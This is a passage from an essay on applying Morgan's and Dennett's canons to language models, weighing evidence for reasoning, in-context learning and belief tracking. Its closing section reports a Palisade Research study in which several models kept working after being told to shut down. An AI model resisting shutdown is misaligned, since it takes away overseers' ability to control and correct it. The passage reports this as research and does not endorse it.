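The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a rule much like Morgan's canon in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck, 2018) quotes the rule, which is that we should not credit a creature with comprehension "if the competence observed can be explained without appeal to comprehension". Competence is the ability to do something well, and comprehension is a grasp of why it works. Dennett wrote the rule for humans and other organisms, but someone who calls a chatbot merely competent because competence alone could explain its answers is applying the rule to a machine. "Can be explained" has the same weakness as Morgan's "can be interpreted", because a mechanism may be able to produce an answer without making that answer probable.

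Clatterbuck argues that Dennett's rule depends on strong assumptions about evolution. In Dennett's account, many animals learn by trial and error, and some can also try out actions in an internal model of the world. Only humans can fully think about their models and choose between them, an ability they acquired with the help of words. Clatterbuck replies that words may have been useful only to creatures that could already grasp abstract relations. Some comprehension would then have come before language, which would make the evolutionary support for the rule doubtful.

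None of this history applies to a language model. And an account in which words helped make human comprehension possible gives no obvious reason to deny comprehension to a system trained on words.

Dennett's work also supports a more generous approach. Van Dijk and colleagues draw on his view that we attribute beliefs and intentions because this lets us predict behaviour without knowing the mechanism that produces it. On this view, it could be reasonable to say that a chatbot believes something if that helps us predict what it will do, even though an engineer could in principle explain every output by arithmetic.

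### Which defences carry over

Arguments from ancestry don't apply to language models, whether they are used to support or oppose attributing humanlike mental processes. De Waal inferred empathy in chimpanzees from their close relationship to humans. Someone on the other side might explain the many differences between humans and apes by one major change in the human lineage, which Clatterbuck notes can seem simpler than a separate change for each difference. But a language model and a human have no common ancestor from which they could have inherited a mental process. If a model writes as people do, it does so because it trained on what people wrote.

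Morgan assumed that a new faculty evolves only if it brings an advantage. Training a language model is roughly similar, because it favours changes that improve prediction. But this doesn't favour lower mechanisms in general. New training text contains new sums, and a network that has only memorised old ones will often get them wrong, so learning to add would improve its predictions.

The worry about over-attribution does apply to language models, since people readily see a mind behind fluent text, and so do the replies to it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe that researchers often warn that a model may succeed at a task without having the real ability, but hardly ever that it may fail despite having it. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to restrain anthropomorphism, but they object to fighting one bias with another and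 quote Sober, who recommends empiricism instead.

The defence from simplicity is weaker for models than for animals, because we can describe the rival mechanisms exactly. Suppose a network can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999. A table of memorised answers would need a million entries, while a general procedure would need only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. For numbers of up to six digits, the table grows to a trillion entries, but the procedure stays the same.

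Looking up an answer in a table is a lower process than calculating it, since it requires no grasp of how numbers combine. Whether it is also simpler depends on the measure of simplicity, as it did with chimpanzees. A full description of the table is far longer than one of the calculation method, but the table needs fewer steps for each answer, because one look is enough.

A sceptic could suppose that the network has memorised only a few thousand common sums. This explanation requires only a short table, but it predicts that the network will fail on most other sums, and anyone can check whether it does.

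### What human text does to the evidence

The origin of a model does change the likelihoods. Suppose a model writes out a correct, step-by-step solution to a logic puzzle. It may have worked through the steps, or it may have reproduced a pattern from its training text without working through them. If the training text contained no solutions to puzzles like this one, the solution might have a probability of 0.5 under the first explanation and 0.01 under the second. The evidence would then favour reasoning by 50 to 1.

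But people have published many solved puzzles. If the training text includes thousands of this kind, a model that only reproduces patterns might write a correct solution with a probability of 0.4. The ratio then falls to 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25. (These figures are illustrative.) If both explanations were equally probable beforehand, the solution would raise the probability of reasoning to about 0.98 in the first case and to about 0.56 in the second.

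The evidence is now very weak, but it doesn't favour the lower explanation. If we still think that the model was reproducing a pattern, we need another reason, such as a prior probability. A prior that favours patterns by 4 to 1 would leave patterns more probable by 3.2 to 1. But we would have to justify that prior, and the model's training on human text doesn't justify it, because that text also contained many examples from which the model could learn to reason.

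A puzzle that requires an unfamiliar kind of step would be more informative, as the new latch was with Tony. But it is hard to know how new the puzzle is. Grzankowski and colleagues note that companies often keep their training data secret, and that a test with only the names changed may not be new in any useful sense. They think it is unclear how much novelty is enough.

A model can also fail because of a pattern it has learned. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, users found that chatbots still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the surgeon was male. This is good evidence that the chatbots followed a familiar pattern in those cases. It is weaker evidence that they could not reason, because a system that can reason may still answer a familiar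 question out of habit. People make a similar mistake when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark and answer "two", without noticing that the question should have named Noah.

### Learning a task from the prompt

Researchers can compare memorising with generalising much more precisely when they control everything a network trains on. They have done this for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For instance, a prompt might list several words with their translations and leave the last translation blank. The model may have learned how to work out a new task from examples or, on the deflationary reading, it may only recognise a task from training.

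In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three artificial problems. The simplest uses a fixed set of urns, each with a different mix of balls. A program chooses an urn, draws balls from it one at a time, putting each one back, and trains the network to predict the next ball.

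A memorising predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the urns used in training. It calculates the probability of each urn, given the balls drawn so far, and averages the urns' colour mixes, weighted by those probabilities. A generalising predictor allows for any mix of colours, including mixes that never occurred in training. It counts the balls of each colour drawn so far and adds one to each count, so no colour gets a probability of zero.

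Suppose there were only two training urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After one red ball, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.68 and the generalising predictor gives it 0.67, so we could hardly tell them apart. After ten red balls in a row, the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first urn and gives red a probability of 0.80, while the generalising predictor gives it 11/12, or about 0.92. A network that gives red a probability of 0.91 at that point is evidently behaving like the generalising predictor.

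Wurgaft and colleagues made this comparison by calculating how far the network's predictions were from those of each predictor. They converted the difference into a relative distance score, where 0 means the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 means it matches the memorising one.

Networks trained on few tasks came to behave like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many tasks behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network often generalised first and shifted towards memorising as training continued. Someone who always preferred the deflationary reading would have been right about some of these networks and wrong about others, and could have been wrong about a network early in training but right about it later.

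These networks generalised before they memorised, which is also awkward for Morgan's picture of a higher faculty building on a lower one. Generalising seems to be the higher process here, at least on Steward's suggestion that lower processes are less flexible. Counting balls is arguably not a sophisticated process, but that suggests we can't use the psychological scale to rank the two predictors.

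### A local reason to prefer the simpler mechanism

Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the change to a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memorising predictor predicts the training sequences better, but it has to store every training task, so its description grows with the number of tasks. Ideally, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that implements it. Nobody can calculate this in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor and measured the smallest resulting file.

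They then treated training as if it were Bayesian updating. The simpler predictor has the higher prior probability, and training data gradually add evidence for the more accurate one:

log odds of memorising over generalising = γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training. ΔL is how much better, on average, the memorising predictor does on the training sequences. ΔK is that predictor's extra complexity, adjusted for how strongly the network penalises complexity. The numbers γ and α describe how fast the evidence accumulates.

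Suppose γ × ΔL is 0.1, α is 0.5 and ΔK is 20. After 10,000 training steps, the log odds are 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, which strongly favours generalising. They reach zero at 40,000 steps, and by 90,000 steps they are +10, which favours memorising just as strongly. If the extra complexity doubles to 40, the crossover comes at 160,000 steps, four times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly predicted, and mostly found, that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks.

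Their formula used only three fitted numbers for each problem and closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under training conditions not used for fitting. In the regression problem, it accounted for about 97% of the variation on average. The odds it gave the two predictors also correlated with the relative distances at 0.98 or 0.99.

A bias of this kind could supply the local justification that Sober asks for when someone appeals to simplicity. The claim that training has this bias is about how a particular kind of system acquires its mechanisms, on a stated measure of simplicity, and experiments can test it. If training favours mechanisms with short descriptions, those mechanisms have a higher prior probability in a trained network. In these experiments, that is a reason to expect generalising, so simplicity counts against the deflationary reading until the training data outweigh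 it.

This justification is limited, however. Wurgaft and colleagues assumed a bias towards simplicity and showed that the assumption fits their data, but they did not observe the bias directly. They admit that the link between a program's length and how easily a transformer can implement it is probably less simple than they assumed. They also found that wider networks penalised complexity less and memorised more. Chatbots are far larger than these networks, which suggests a weaker bias, but they also train on far more varied tasks, which suggests more generalising. We can't tell from the urn experiments which effect is greater.

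### A race between circuits, or one process cut short

Later experiments suggest that simplicity may not be the whole explanation. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols. A fixed set of random rules generated the sequences, and each rule set the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one. The networks used four strategies, each of which involved either memorising the rules or generalising to new ones, and relying either on how often single symbols occurred or on which symbols followed which.

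Gibson and colleagues also looked for the mechanism behind each strategy by disabling a network's connections one at a time and measuring how much its predictions changed. They traced a separate circuit for each strategy. The more advanced memorising circuit builds an internal summary of which rule produced the sequence. When they moved this summary from a sequence made by rule B into a network processing a sequence made by rule A, the network's predictions followed rule B. Comparative psychologists can rarely intervene in an animal's mind this precisely.

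The networks trained on fewer than about 94 rules began to memorise without first learning the better way to generalise, while those trained on more rules learned it abruptly. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Whichever becomes reliable first gets more of the training signal, and the other stops improving. To test this, they slowed down the generalising circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold. Helping the memorising circuit instead, by telling the network which rule was in use, raised the threshold about tenfold.

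Neither intervention made generalising a more complex strategy. If the race explains the threshold, we need to know which mechanism a network learns faster, as well as which has the shorter description. Simpler mechanisms may often be faster to learn, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, distinguish memorising from generalising less sharply. They studied kernel machines, simpler learners that cannot develop new internal features, on prompts that give examples of an unknown linear rule. A kernel machine first learned the average of the training tasks. With more data it came close to the generalising solution, and their theory predicts that with enough data it would memorise the tasks completely.

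They found that the generalising solution is approximately the memorising solution with its more complicated terms left out, so generalising here is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution". If so, memorising and generalising are stages of one process, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two the machine is using. Gibson and colleagues found separate circuits, but they studied different learners and problems, so the results don't contradict each other. This finding does show that a sceptic and an enthusiast could both describe the same machine correctly.

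Similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. Gibson and colleagues show that, with certain designs, a circuit like the one for memorising can generalise as well as the usual generalising circuit. Matching a network's outputs to a predictor's therefore shows what the network computes, but doesn't always show how the network computes it.

With chatbots, it is hard to establish even that their predictions match those of ideal Bayesian inference. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the ideal predictions for natural-language tasks, so earlier work on such tasks can't distinguish real Bayesian inference from heuristics or memorised templates.

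### Explaining the mind away

Without that sort of control, sceptics about chatbots often rely on debunking arguments, which use facts about how a model came to produce an output to undermine a mental explanation of that output. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish arguments that the mental explanation is unnecessary from arguments that the model's history rules it out.

To show that a mental explanation is unnecessary, they say, a sceptic needs an alternative that competes with it and is better. "It is just multiplying matrices" often doesn't compete with a mental explanation, just as explaining a person's actions in terms of her nerves and muscles needn't compete with explaining them in terms of what she wants. A sceptic who thinks the lower-level explanation excludes the mental one for a chatbot must explain why the same isn't true of people.

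Even when two explanations compete, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that parsimony decides between them only if all else is equal, which it usually isn't. "It was trained to predict text" can explain any output after the fact, whether the model solved a puzzle or failed it, so it predicts very little. "It is all association" has much the same problem.

A sceptic can avoid this objection by being more specific. The hypothesis that a model matches surface patterns predicts that small changes in wording will often make the model fail. Grzankowski and colleagues recognise that this prediction comes from the claim about pattern matching, not from the fact that the model was trained on text. So their criticism rules out a deflationary reading that appeals only to training on text, but not the testable version. They also grant that training text competes with the mental explanation when a model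 reports having experiences, because the text is full of such reports.

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues made the other kind of argument. They wrote that a language model's text can't rest on any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent what people think in order to predict their writing or give answers they prefer. This reply shows only that a model could have learned to do this, but that is enough to rebut an argument that it couldn't have.

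Their own position, "modest inflationism", is less convincing as a starting point. They hold that we may attribute mental states to a system that appears to have a mind, unless we have reason to think the appearance is misleading. This is a default in favour of the higher explanation, and an Evidentialist would object to it for the same reason as to the canon. When a system trained on human writing sounds human, we already have some reason to think the appearance could mislead.

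Grzankowski and colleagues limit this default to mental states that require relatively little, such as belief, meaning an internal state that represents something and influences behaviour in the right way. They are more cautious about consciousness. Someone might object that they make the claim trivial by choosing a definition that models could meet. They answer that the definition picks out a real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. Their answer seems fair, but experiments still have to establish whether a given model has such states, and people's readiness to speak of its beliefs does little to settle the question.

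### Judging models by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" to mean the mistake of assuming that if a model solves a problem differently from humans, its method can't be general. They argue that competence depends on how far the method extends. A model with a general procedure for adding is competent at addition even if no human adds that way, while a model with a giant table of sums is not, because it can't add numbers the table doesn't cover.

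They consider the objection that humans are the only proper standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They accept that researchers must start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. They also want to define abilities by the procedure a system follows, not what it is made of, because otherwise no experiment could show that a computer has them. This works well for addition but is more contentious for pain, since some philosophers think that feeling pain requires a body, and choosing a definition doesn't prove them wrong.

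The other mistake they describe is auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Geiping and colleagues, a network had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. The network ranked the wrong answer, "jars", above "glow sticks" after a few computation steps, but reversed the ranking after more steps. The weights and the sentence were the same, so the early failure did not show that the network could not solve the problem.

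But if researchers can blame any failure on an auxiliary factor, no failure will count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. This has the same flaw as inventing a new lower explanation after every success. Researchers had this kind of dispute over letter puzzles, in which the solver must apply one change, such as ABC becoming ABE, to other letters. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models did as well as people or better. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting, which those models did badly without a programming tool.

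We can put the dispute in terms of likelihoods, again with invented figures. Suppose a model that can't reason by analogy would fail a scrambled puzzle with a probability of 0.95. If a model that can reason by analogy but can't count would fail with a probability of 0.8, a failure favours the hypothesis that the model can't reason by analogy by only about 1.2 to 1. If a model that can do both would fail with a probability of 0.1, the ratio is 9.5 to 1. So researchers should give the model a tool that counts for it and run the test again. If it then solves the puzzles, the reply was probably right, and if it still fails, an inability to count can't explain the failure.

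## Testing whether language models track beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that people can be wrong. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The child has to say what Sam believes is in the bag, and the right answer is chocolate. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The child has to say where John will look for the cat.

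If a language model outputs that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may track beliefs, meaning it represents what Sam believes separately from what is in the bag. It may match a surface cue, for example by repeating the label. Or it may recall the test from its training text. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 probably included earlier collections of such tasks.

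All three explanations predict the right answer to the original story, so that answer is as little help in choosing between them as Tony's trick was at a familiar gate. Their predictions differ when researchers alter the story.

| Story | Tracking beliefs | Following the label | Recalling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | Right | Right |
| New names and objects | Right | Right | Often wrong |
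| Transparent bag | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The table simplifies in two ways. A model that recalls the test only loosely might still answer correctly when the names are changed, and would then behave much like one that follows the label. A model that tracks beliefs will answer correctly about the transparent bag only if it also works out that Sam can see the popcorn, and the table assumes that it does, which is an auxiliary assumption.

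### The early dispute

For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote new stories that could not have been in the training data of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They made 16 versions of each of 12 stories, 192 in all. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while he watches or while he is out of the room. Each version mentions both places equally often, and they balanced which place came first and which came last, so a model that always chose the first place mentioned would be right half the time.

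GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the participants who remained after Trott and colleagues excluded nearly half, mostly for failing questions about where the object really was. Among all participants who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

GPT-3's answers depended on both what Sean had seen and how the last sentence was worded. The model leaned towards the book's original location when that sentence began "Sean thinks the book is in the", and towards its current location when the sentence described Sean going to get the book. This may be because people often write "thinks" when somebody is mistaken. The results don't fit either pure belief tracking or the simplest kind of cue matching.

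In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind, or mindreading, might have emerged in language models without anyone designing it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the tasks in his study, about the level of a nine-year-old. In the version he published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). That version included control trials to exclude simple heuristics, which may be why a stronger model got a lower score.

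Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied to the first version within weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he gave GPT-3.5 eight altered stories. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In the cat story, the model gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it to the box.

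The last result is consistent with a different shortcut. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) mentions the worry that someone could pass false-belief tasks just by assuming that the main character will make a mistake. A model that did this would predict that both John and Mark will go to the wrong place.

GPT-3.5 didn't fail every question. In one, Sam is delighted to have found the transparent bag, and Ullman asked the model to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating. It favored popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of his paper reported the opposite result, and he traced the difference to an extra space in the prompt. The space has nothing to do with what Sam believes, so this too suggests that surface features influenced the answer.

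### Ullman's case for scepticism

Ullman concluded that the "simplest answer" was that these models had not learned anything like theory of mind. He didn't say how he measured simplicity, but he didn't need to. GPT-3.5 would be unlikely to fail so many of these stories so confidently if it reliably tracked beliefs, but it would probably fail them if it followed the label or a familiar plot.

He also argued that a failure should outweigh an average of many successes. Suppose a machine gets a hundred easy products right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. We shouldn't report that it has learned 99% of multiplication, because it may have memorised the easy answers. The law of likelihood supports this conclusion, since a machine with a memorised table would also get the easy products right, and only the hard one helps us tell memorising from multiplying. But getting the hard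 product right would also be strong evidence, so failures don't count for more as a general rule.

Ullman's third recommendation was to "start by presuming strongly" that a model lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none. This makes the lower explanation the default hypothesis. The recommendation faces the same objection as the Conservative Canon, since observers' bias doesn't change which explanation a controlled test favours.

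Ullman was more persuasive in answering Kosinski, who had argued that if models pass the tests we give to children, either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman replied that a test can be good for children and poor for models, because we know that children learn from far less text and have reason to think that children and models are built differently. A model that has read many similar stories might pass without any grasp of beliefs, just as it might solve a published logic puzzle without working it out. A pass would therefore be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a child.

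### Twenty altered stories

A researcher can make the test more informative by altering the stories and fixing the predictions beforehand. Suppose that a model that tracks beliefs would answer each of 20 altered stories correctly with a probability of 0.9, and a model that matches cues would do so with a probability of 0.5. If the answers are independent and the model gets k of them right, the likelihood ratio of tracking to cue matching is:

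(0.9 / 0.5)^k × (0.1 / 0.5)^(20 − k)

Each correct answer multiplies the ratio by 1.8, and each wrong answer divides it by 5.

| Correct answers | Favoured explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Tracking beliefs | About 1,570 to 1 |
| 15 | Tracking beliefs | About 2 to 1 |
| 14 | Matching cues | About 4 to 1 |
| 10 | Matching cues | About 27,000 to 1 |

These ratios are large because small differences multiply over 20 stories. The ratios also depend heavily on the assumed rates. If cues gave the right answer 80% of the time, 18 correct answers would favour tracking by only about 2 to 1. If a model that tracks beliefs got only 70% right, perhaps because the stories are confusing, 10 correct answers would favour cue matching by about 6 to 1 instead of 27,000 to 1.

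The score that cue matching predicts depends on how the researcher alters the stories. Trott and colleagues balanced the order in which their stories mentioned the two places, so a model that always picks the first one mentioned should score 50%. In Ullman's stories about the bag, the label always points to the wrong answer, so a model that follows the label should score much lower. If cue matching predicts a score of 10% and belief tracking predicts 90%, 10 correct answers out of 20 favour neither explanation, because 50% is equally far from both predictions.

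The stories may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 20 stories are 10 pairs whose stories differ only in names, and the model always gives the same answer to both stories in a pair. The researcher then has only 10 independent observations, so 18 correct answers favour tracking by about 40 to 1, and 10 correct answers favour cue matching by about 165 to 1.

The count can also hide a pattern. Suppose the 10 correct answers are all about opaque containers and the 10 wrong ones are all about transparent ones. A model that follows labels would produce this pattern, but so would one that tracks beliefs and fails to work out what people can see through clear plastic. If every answer has a probability of 0.9 under each explanation, the 20 answers together are about 127,000 times as probable under either one as under the hypothesis that the model has a 50% chance of being right on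 every story. The results don't favour either explanation over the other, so the researcher needs a different story to distinguish them.

### Finding out why a model fails

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, ran such an experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 14 stories about transparent containers and asked each question 20 times. The model had to choose between the contents and the label, so guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-4 scored about 20%, which suggests the label misled it. They then added one missing step at a time.

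| Change to the story | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Character reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| Character also recognises what is inside | 90% |
| Character instead recognises what the label says | 27% |

The misleading label was present every time, so if GPT-4 had simply been following it, telling the model that the character recognised the contents should not have helped, as it did. The longer story also put more words between the label and the question, but an equally long version in which the character recognised what the label said helped much less. The results therefore favour the explanation that GPT-4 could use information about what the character knew but failed to infer that she would recognise what she looked at.

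This doesn't fully explain away GPT-4's errors, because, as Pi and colleagues point out, the step from looking at something to recognising it is arguably part of theory of mind. They conclude that the models did more than match patterns but were less robust than people. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% on the version that GPT-4 mostly solved, so the same explanation may not apply to both models.

Hu and colleagues report an experiment in which people also did worse on these stories after such alterations, although the models did much worse. Researchers who assume that anyone with theory of mind would score nearly 100% therefore overstate how damaging each failure is.

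Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found a different reason for failure in the faux pas test. In a typical story, a visitor insults some curtains without knowing that her host has just bought them. The test asks whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled, while LLaMA2-70B did as well as people or better.

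A model might fail because it can't infer what the speaker knew, or because it makes the inference but doesn't give an answer that the story leaves unstated. Strachan and colleagues reworded the question to ask whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or that she didn't. This should improve the results of a model that is only being cautious, but not those of a model that can't make the inference. They concluded that the GPT models did poorly because of excessive caution, not a failure of inference.

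An example with invented numbers shows why the rewording helps. Suppose each kind of model has a 0.9 probability of failing the original question. A failure then favours neither explanation. If the cautious model has a 0.95 probability of answering the reworded question correctly, and the other model has a 0.5 probability, ten correct answers in a row favour the cautious explanation by about 600 to 1.

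But a model that always answers "she didn't know" would also get all ten right. LLaMA2-70B's high score may have come from a bias towards attributing ignorance. To detect this bias, researchers need matching stories in which the speaker did know, just as Trott and colleagues needed versions in which Sean watched Anna move the book.

An Evidentialist would draw limited conclusions from single results. With the rates assumed for the 20 stories, one success raises the probability of belief tracking from 0.5 to about 0.64, which is hardly enough to endorse it. If a model has answered 18 of 20 correctly, one more failure lowers the likelihood ratio from about 1,570 to 315, which still strongly favours tracking. GPT-4's failure with transparent containers is evidence about how it handles transparent containers, but much weaker evidence about how it handles a moved book, and weaker still about a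 later model.

### Predicting an opponent

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because researchers use different standards for theory of mind. Some say a model has it if it gives the answers people give, while others also require it to reach those answers by the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues prefer the second standard. By the first, some models already do very well. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) used new, handwritten questions about nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another believes a third knows. GPT-4 reached adult level overall and beat adults on questions with six levels of nesting. But outscoring adults doesn't show that GPT-4 reasons as people do, and might even suggest that it doesn't.

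Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tried to infer the computation behind a long series of choices. They ran 2,099 copies of several language models and tested 251 people in two games. In one, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adjusted to the player's past choices over 150 rounds. GPT-5 averaged 0.533 per round, not significantly different from people's 0.545. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371, but 0.556 when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

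Sohail and colleagues then compared several explanations of these choices. In the lowest explanation, the player repeats choices that have brought high rewards and doesn't represent the opponent. In a higher one, the player predicts the opponent's behavior from the opponent's past choices. In the highest, the player also considers how its own choices will change what the opponent does. They scored these explanations by estimated predictive accuracy, which the Akaike criterion also estimates. The highest explanation scored best for both people and GPT-5.

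The best-scoring explanation on the list did not always fit a model's behavior well. For GPT-4.1 without the extra instruction, the lowest explanation scored best. But when Sohail and colleagues simulated a player that followed this explanation, the simulated player worked in 59% of rounds, whereas GPT-4.1 had worked in about 5%. The simulated player for GPT-5 matched GPT-5's earnings and how often it worked, but changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

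In the second game, rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat the human average against all three computer opponents, and it was the only group that did better as the opponents became more sophisticated. However, the models saw a list of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them. The games give some evidence that GPT-5 predicts an opponent's choices and doesn't just repeat rewarded ones. They can't show how it does this, and Sohail and colleagues accept that they could not study the mechanism because the models are closed.

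### Looking inside the network

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how three models with public weights track characters' beliefs. They report most of their results for Llama-3-70B, but also tested a larger Llama model and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The right answer is "unknown" if that character could not know. For each experiment, they used 80 examples that the model answered correctly.

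Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues took the model's internal activity just before the answer in the second story and copied it into the same point in the first. The model processes text in a series of layers, and when they copied activity from layers after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea", so by then the model had already retrieved the drink.

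Copying activity from layers 34 to 52 in the second story into the first changed the answer to "beer", which is the right answer to neither question. This makes sense if the middle layers hold a pointer to a position in the story and not the name of a drink. The pointer from the second story refers to the drink mentioned first, which in the first story is beer. The network had linked each character and container to a drink by order of appearance, and later used that link to find the answer.

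Other stories state whether one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues took the model's internal activity for that sentence from a story in which the character can see and copied it into a story in which she can't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink, so it depended on an internal record of who could see whom.

These results are strong evidence against simple recall. If the model had memorised the answers, we would have no reason to expect the swap to make it answer "beer", as it consistently did. The results also count against the hypothesis that it only repeats the last drink mentioned or follows some other cue unrelated to the characters.

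These results are weaker evidence for theory of mind in general. Prakash and colleagues built their main stories from templates that stated outright who could see what, so the model didn't have to infer this from details such as a transparent bag or a turned back. They also studied only examples that the model had answered correctly, so the mechanism they describe may not be the one at work when a model fails. A network could also use the same kind of pointer to track who owns which cup, so the pointer counts as a record of beliefs, if it does at all, because it changes with what each character can see.

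### If a deflationary reading always remains

A sceptic can answer each of these results with another deflationary reading. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) raise a version of this concern in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study. They say Morgan's canon may lack justification, but they think it is a mistake to overlook associative learning, and they ask researchers to test for it in language models. The request is reasonable because it is for an experimental test of a specific rival explanation.

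The claim that some deflationary reading must remain, without specifying which, has no definite likelihood, just like the claim that "it is all association". A sceptic who proposes a new cue after each success still has to say what that cue predicts for the next story.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes a view that models only imitate the ability to understand minds without possessing it. Experimenters can test whether the imitation breaks down when the bag in a false-belief task is transparent. If it would never break down in any test, no behaviour could favour either description, and the disagreement must be about the mechanism or the meaning of "possess".

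Ullman gives the sceptic a better argument. We would answer a person who said "have a nice day", but we can ignore a recording of the same words because we know that a simple detector triggers it. He says we could likewise accept that a model passes every test and still doubt that it has theory of mind. But the argument works for the recording because we know its mechanism. To use it against a language model, a sceptic needs evidence about the model's mechanism, and in the case that Prakash and colleagues studied, that evidence counts against the model working like a recording. As in the dispute over chimpanzees, a deflationary explanation that has to include who saw what, and how that changes the answer, begins to look like an account of how the model tracks beliefs.

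One deflationary reading becomes more serious over time. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a company trains its model on the stories the model failed. They compare this to a machine that looks up answers to multiplication problems in a table and adds an entry after every mistake, so that its score keeps rising but it never learns to multiply. Partly for this reason, Ullman declined to publish a large set of altered stories, and he apologised in a footnote because even the eight he did publish would probably cause trouble for later researchers.

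On this reading, a model should do well on published stories and worse on new ones of the same kind. If an updated model solved Ullman's eight stories but failed most of a fresh set, that would favour the lookup table, whereas equal success on both would favour a more general ability. Hu and colleagues point out that once researchers have sent new stories to a company's model, the company may train on them, so they recommend open models, which researchers can keep unchanged between tests.

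## Reading goals and self-reports in language models

If a language model keeps working after a user tells it to shut down, it may have the goal of staying on. If it reports having a thought, it may be describing something going on inside it. Each behaviour also has a deflationary reading, and a mistake in either direction could do harm. Engineers who wrongly dismiss a goal may release a system they can't control, and those who wrongly infer one may work on the wrong problem. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes similar risks in judging whether a system is conscious. People might use conscious systems as mere tools, or they might give the consideration they owe to humans and animals to machines that feel nothing.

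### Three readings of a refused shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the results for thirteen models, later published by Schlatter and colleagues. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

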